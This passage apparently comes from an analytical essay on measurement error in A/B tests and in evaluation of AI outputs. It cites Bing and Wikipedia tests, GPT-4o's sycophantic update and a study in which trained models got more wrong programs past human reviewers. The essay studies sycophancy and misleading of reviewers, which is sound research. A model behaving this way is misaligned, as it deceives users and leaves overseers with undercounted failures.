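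The 55% gain was far larger in percentage terms than anything at Bing, but it was only about two standard errors above zero. The Bing result of 1.525% was much smaller, but it was far too large relative to its standard error to be explained by chance. Whether a large measured effect is real thus depends on its size relative to the standard error, and also on whether the test had problems that the standard error does not account for, such as bugs. When the foundation that runs Wikipedia tested rounded corners on its donation box, it measured a 15% drop. Staff found this implausible, and an outside statistician traced it to a bug in how the test assigned users or recorded the data.

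### Errors that leave no record

The Bing tests are the only one of these records that supports an estimate of a tail. The researchers did not know the true effect of any single change, but they knew that the error was nearly Gaussian, so they could infer the distribution of true effects from the measured ones. When a person or a language model judges an essay, the shape of the error is unknown, and measuring its tail requires knowing the true quality of many essays, including those with extreme scores.

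That is rarely possible outside tasks with checkable answers, and even there the samples are often too small to catch rare, very large mistakes. Coarse scales also hide such mistakes, because a seriously harmful reply and a useless one can receive the same unearned thumbs-up.

Published cases are also a poor guide to how often selection fails. Wahi recorded problems encountered during other work and warns against inferring their relative frequency. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but does not report how sycophantic the others were. Companies have little reason to write about an update that went well, and people are more likely to retell a dramatic failure than a dull one. The most striking reports are therefore likely to be exaggerated, just as the highest score in a batch is likely to be too high.

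Other failures are never recorded because reviewers approve the wrong outputs. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model failed some problems both before and after training. Reviewers caught about 70% of the wrong programs for those problems before training and 52% afterwards. A company relying on the same reviewers would have logged about a quarter fewer failures after training, although the model still failed all of those problems.
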